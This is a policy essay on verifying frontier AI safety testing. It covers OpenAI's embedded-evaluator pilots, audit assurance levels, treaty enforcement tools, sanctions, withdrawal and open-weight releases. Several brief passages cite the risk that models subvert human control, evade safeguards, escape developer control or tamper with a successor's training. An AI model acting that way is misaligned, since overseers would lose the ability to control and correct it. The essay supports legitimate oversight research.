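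OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to carry out the assessments it had promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

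| The Forum's condition | Terms of the OpenAI pilots |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |
| Several organisations take part and make their disagreements known | Four organisations, mostly on different subjects |
| Evaluators can be open about methods, access and findings | Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work |
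| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and loss of funding | OpenAI has a procedure for disputes |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, data and staff |

The assessors' access falls furthest short of what an enforceable agreement would need. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage an employee who knows about an unreported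 test from coming forward. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The claim about standards is largely true, which is a good argument for creating an international one. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

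Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the pilots, since OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but still say plainly that they do not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, is harsher and argues that an investigation is not independent if its subject decides much of what the investigators examine. Apollo's right to describe what it could not see is valuable because, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may have to leave out the claim but can still report the refusal.

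Anthropic's scheme has met similar doubts. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether it will create meaningful oversight.

Better access would not be enough, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with all the access an employee has could still learn little if the available tests are poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is "very difficult" to make sure that test results reveal much about other settings.

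Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This would suit a duty to red-team, because an outsider with the test log can check a claim such as "the team found two successful attack methods against version 7.1 in 240 hours", whereas nobody can check the claim that a model is safe.

### Four levels of assurance

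People who use an audit need to know how much the auditor relied on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI; matches the best current practice |
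| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at AAL-1 could confirm that a red-team report matches the log the developer handed over, but might not discover a second log. At AAL-2, the auditor could look for signs of a second log in staff interviews and computing records. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out deception by a developer that had prepared for those checks too.

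The level an agreement needs therefore depends on how much the parties trust each other. France and Canada could probably accept AAL-2 audits of each other's companies. The United States and China would each suspect the other's government of helping to hide something, and would want more certainty than anyone can yet provide. The White House accord doesn't specify a level for the outside auditors it promises.

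Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. An international agreement could give that role to one body for all its members, so that a developer couldn't hire its auditor in the least demanding country.

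### What the treaty proposals offer

Most proposals for a treaty on frontier AI would limit its development, usually by capping the computing power developers may use for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement tools in eight of these proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include short-notice inspections, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Four would build off switches into chips.

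Enforcement can be divided into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, ensuring new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding hidden chips. As dangerous models require less computing power to develop, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 advanced chips) but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Its search for buildings covered only large facilities.

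A duty to test models is in one respect easier to enforce than a limit on training them, because the developer has to produce a report, and releasing a model without one is a visible breach. To enforce a limit, inspectors have to show that nobody anywhere is training a forbidden model.

| Tool | Use for a limit on development | Use for a duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Essential | Helps to find developers that have declared no models |
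| Satellites and power records | Find hidden data centres | Little, except for secret models |
| Inspectors on site | Check what the chips are doing | Check logs, model versions and staff accounts |
| Trusted execution environments | Check declared work without exposing it | Confirm which model the testers attacked |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reveal secret training | Reveal skipped or unreported tests |
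| Switches that turn off chips | Stop forbidden training | Too drastic for most breaches |

Scher and Thiergart treat the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal from limiting training. They identify three difficulties for a government that wants to test another country's model: confirming that it is testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the evaluation effective. They think technology can help with the first two, but the science of evaluation may not be good enough for the third. Most of the technical tools they survey also need years of further research. Physical access can often replace missing technology, so a government that lets inspectors into its data centres does not have to wait for better chips.

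### An atomic energy agency for AI?

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency a few weeks later.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in good time if about 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

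An international AI inspectorate could send inspectors to developers in every member state, keep the register of tests and hold the signed records of model versions. Small countries would gain a say in a body they could not afford alone.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several places. Plutonium is heavy, rare and countable, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them in minutes. Inspectors can check a plutonium store by weighing the material, but they can't measure the quality of a red team that way. Inspectors also come from many countries, and one who copied an unreleased model would leave with most of its value.

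Politics may be the greater obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, from the inspections it requires of all other members. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting those two countries, which could also veto any Security Council action against them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) says that governments took the unprecedented step of accepting nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Few governments seem as worried about AI yet.

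The IAEA's record supports a more modest design. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme because they had little right to look elsewhere. The agency has had wider inspection rights since 1997, but only in countries that accept them.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify governments rather than companies, by checking whether each country properly supervises its own developers. The UN's aviation agency similarly audits national regulators and leaves the airlines to them. For red-teaming, this approach would need far fewer inspectors than an IAEA-style agency, and developers' secrets could stay with their own government. But each government would be judging its own national champions, so the body would need the right to read a sample of the original logs.

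### What a violator could lose

| Sanction | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A national regulator or court | Small compared with the value of an important launch |
| Loss of market access | Any country or bloc where the developer wants to sell | Customers lose the model too |
| Loss of computing supplies | The few governments that control chip production | Existing chips keep working |
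| Public listing | An international body or a group of regulators | Works only if customers, insurers or investors react |

Fines are the easiest penalty to write into existing law, and the EU can already impose them. Courts can also award damages or issue orders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A treaty could require every member to set fines that rise with a company's turnover, so that no country could attract developers by keeping its fines low.

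Losing access to a market hurts a developer more, and it suits a breach of a duty to test because the developer can end the sanction by doing the test. The sanction works best when a large market such as the EU imposes it. If Norway alone banned a model, the developer might barely notice, while Norwegian businesses would have to switch to another supplier.

Cutting off computing supplies would be the most severe sanction. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and that three firms make the fast memory they use. The Netherlands signed the Paris Declaration, but neither the United States nor Taiwan did, so the signatories control only one of these bottlenecks. Withholding machines would also take years to affect a developer that already has full data centres.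 Governments would probably not go that far over a skipped test, but they might if a company repeatedly deceived inspectors.

A sensible agreement would start with public listing, the easiest penalty to impose, then move on to fines and a sales ban, and withhold computing supplies only for deliberate deception. Listing can deter cheating even if it causes only a moderate loss of customers, as long as detection is likely, as the example of the two competing developers showed. The agreement would also fix this sequence in advance, because governments that negotiate each penalty separately will be tempted to spare their own companies.

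### How a country could leave

States are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, but an easy exit weakens every promise in it. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover how a single member may withdraw. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, members generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they can.

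Finke recommends that a limit on AI development last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when members can safely relax it. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is how long the fastest large data centre so far took to build. This notice period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements, and it gives the remaining members time to respond if a country outside the treaty catches up.

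A country that withdraws from a duty to test gains much less, perhaps a few weeks per model. The risk is that a government will withdraw because one of its companies is about to fail a test. The agreement could prevent this by requiring developers to finish every test they had registered before the withdrawal notice period ended. A fixed term would also suit red-teaming, since the methods would need revision every year or two.

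Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's chips and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, despite condemnation and sanctions. A signatory of the Paris Declaration can leave without announcing it.

### Countries that refuse to join

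Members cannot inspect a developer in a country outside the agreement, but they can decide what it may sell to them. Shipping already works this way. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum, port inspectors in Europe, and later Canada, board foreign ships and can detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. They apply the same safety standards to ships from countries that never accepted the underlying treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, went further by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

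A red-teaming agreement could require a valid test report for every frontier model sold in a member's market, wherever the developer is based. An American or Chinese company would then need the test to sell there, even if its government had not signed the agreement. Members would have to accept tests by any accredited team, including teams from non-member countries, or the rule would look like protection for their own developers.

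This protects the members' customers but not necessarily their hospitals or power stations, which a criminal abroad can attack with a model never offered for sale in the member country. The United States could also retaliate, as Trump has already threatened to do over a European fine. The members would therefore need a market large enough that American companies preferred to comply, and the confirmed signatories of the Paris Declaration probably don't have one without the rest of the EU.

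### Secret models and open weights

A duty that begins at release never applies to a model that a company uses only internally, though such a model can still do harm. Apollo Research argues for embedded evaluators partly because a model might escape its developer's control during internal use or tamper with the training of its successor.

The duty to test would have to begin before a model's release, for example when a training run passes a certain size or when employees start using the model. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to cover a company's strongest internal models at regular intervals, whether or not the company plans to release them. Inspectors could similarly ask every known developer for a list of its models every three months. They would usually know where the data centres are, but they would need computing records and employees willing to talk to find out what runs inside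 them. Governments would almost certainly exempt their own military models, which would leave some of the most dangerous systems outside the agreement.

Releasing a model's weights openly removes several of these problems. Anyone can download the weights, compute the fingerprint and repeat the test, and researchers in countries without an institute often have no other frontier-class model they can study without permission. But the developer cannot recall the files. If a red team finds a serious weakness a week after release, the developer can publish a repaired version and websites can delete the old one, but people who have already downloaded it will still have it.

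Testing and repair therefore have to come before the release. The test also has to assume a stronger attacker, because users can remove the safeguards with further training and make unlimited attempts, and nobody can suspend their accounts. A red team should attack a copy of the model after specialists have tried to remove its safeguards. If that copy gives substantial help with a grave harm, no filter will solve the problem, and the developer would have to keep the weights private or retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge.

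Developers could also release models in stages, first to testing institutes, then as a hosted service they can still switch off, and only then as downloadable files. That would delay open models by some months and disadvantage companies whose business depends on them. A developer outside the agreement could skip the stages. Members could fine companies that build products on an untested model, but they could not stop a private user from downloading it.
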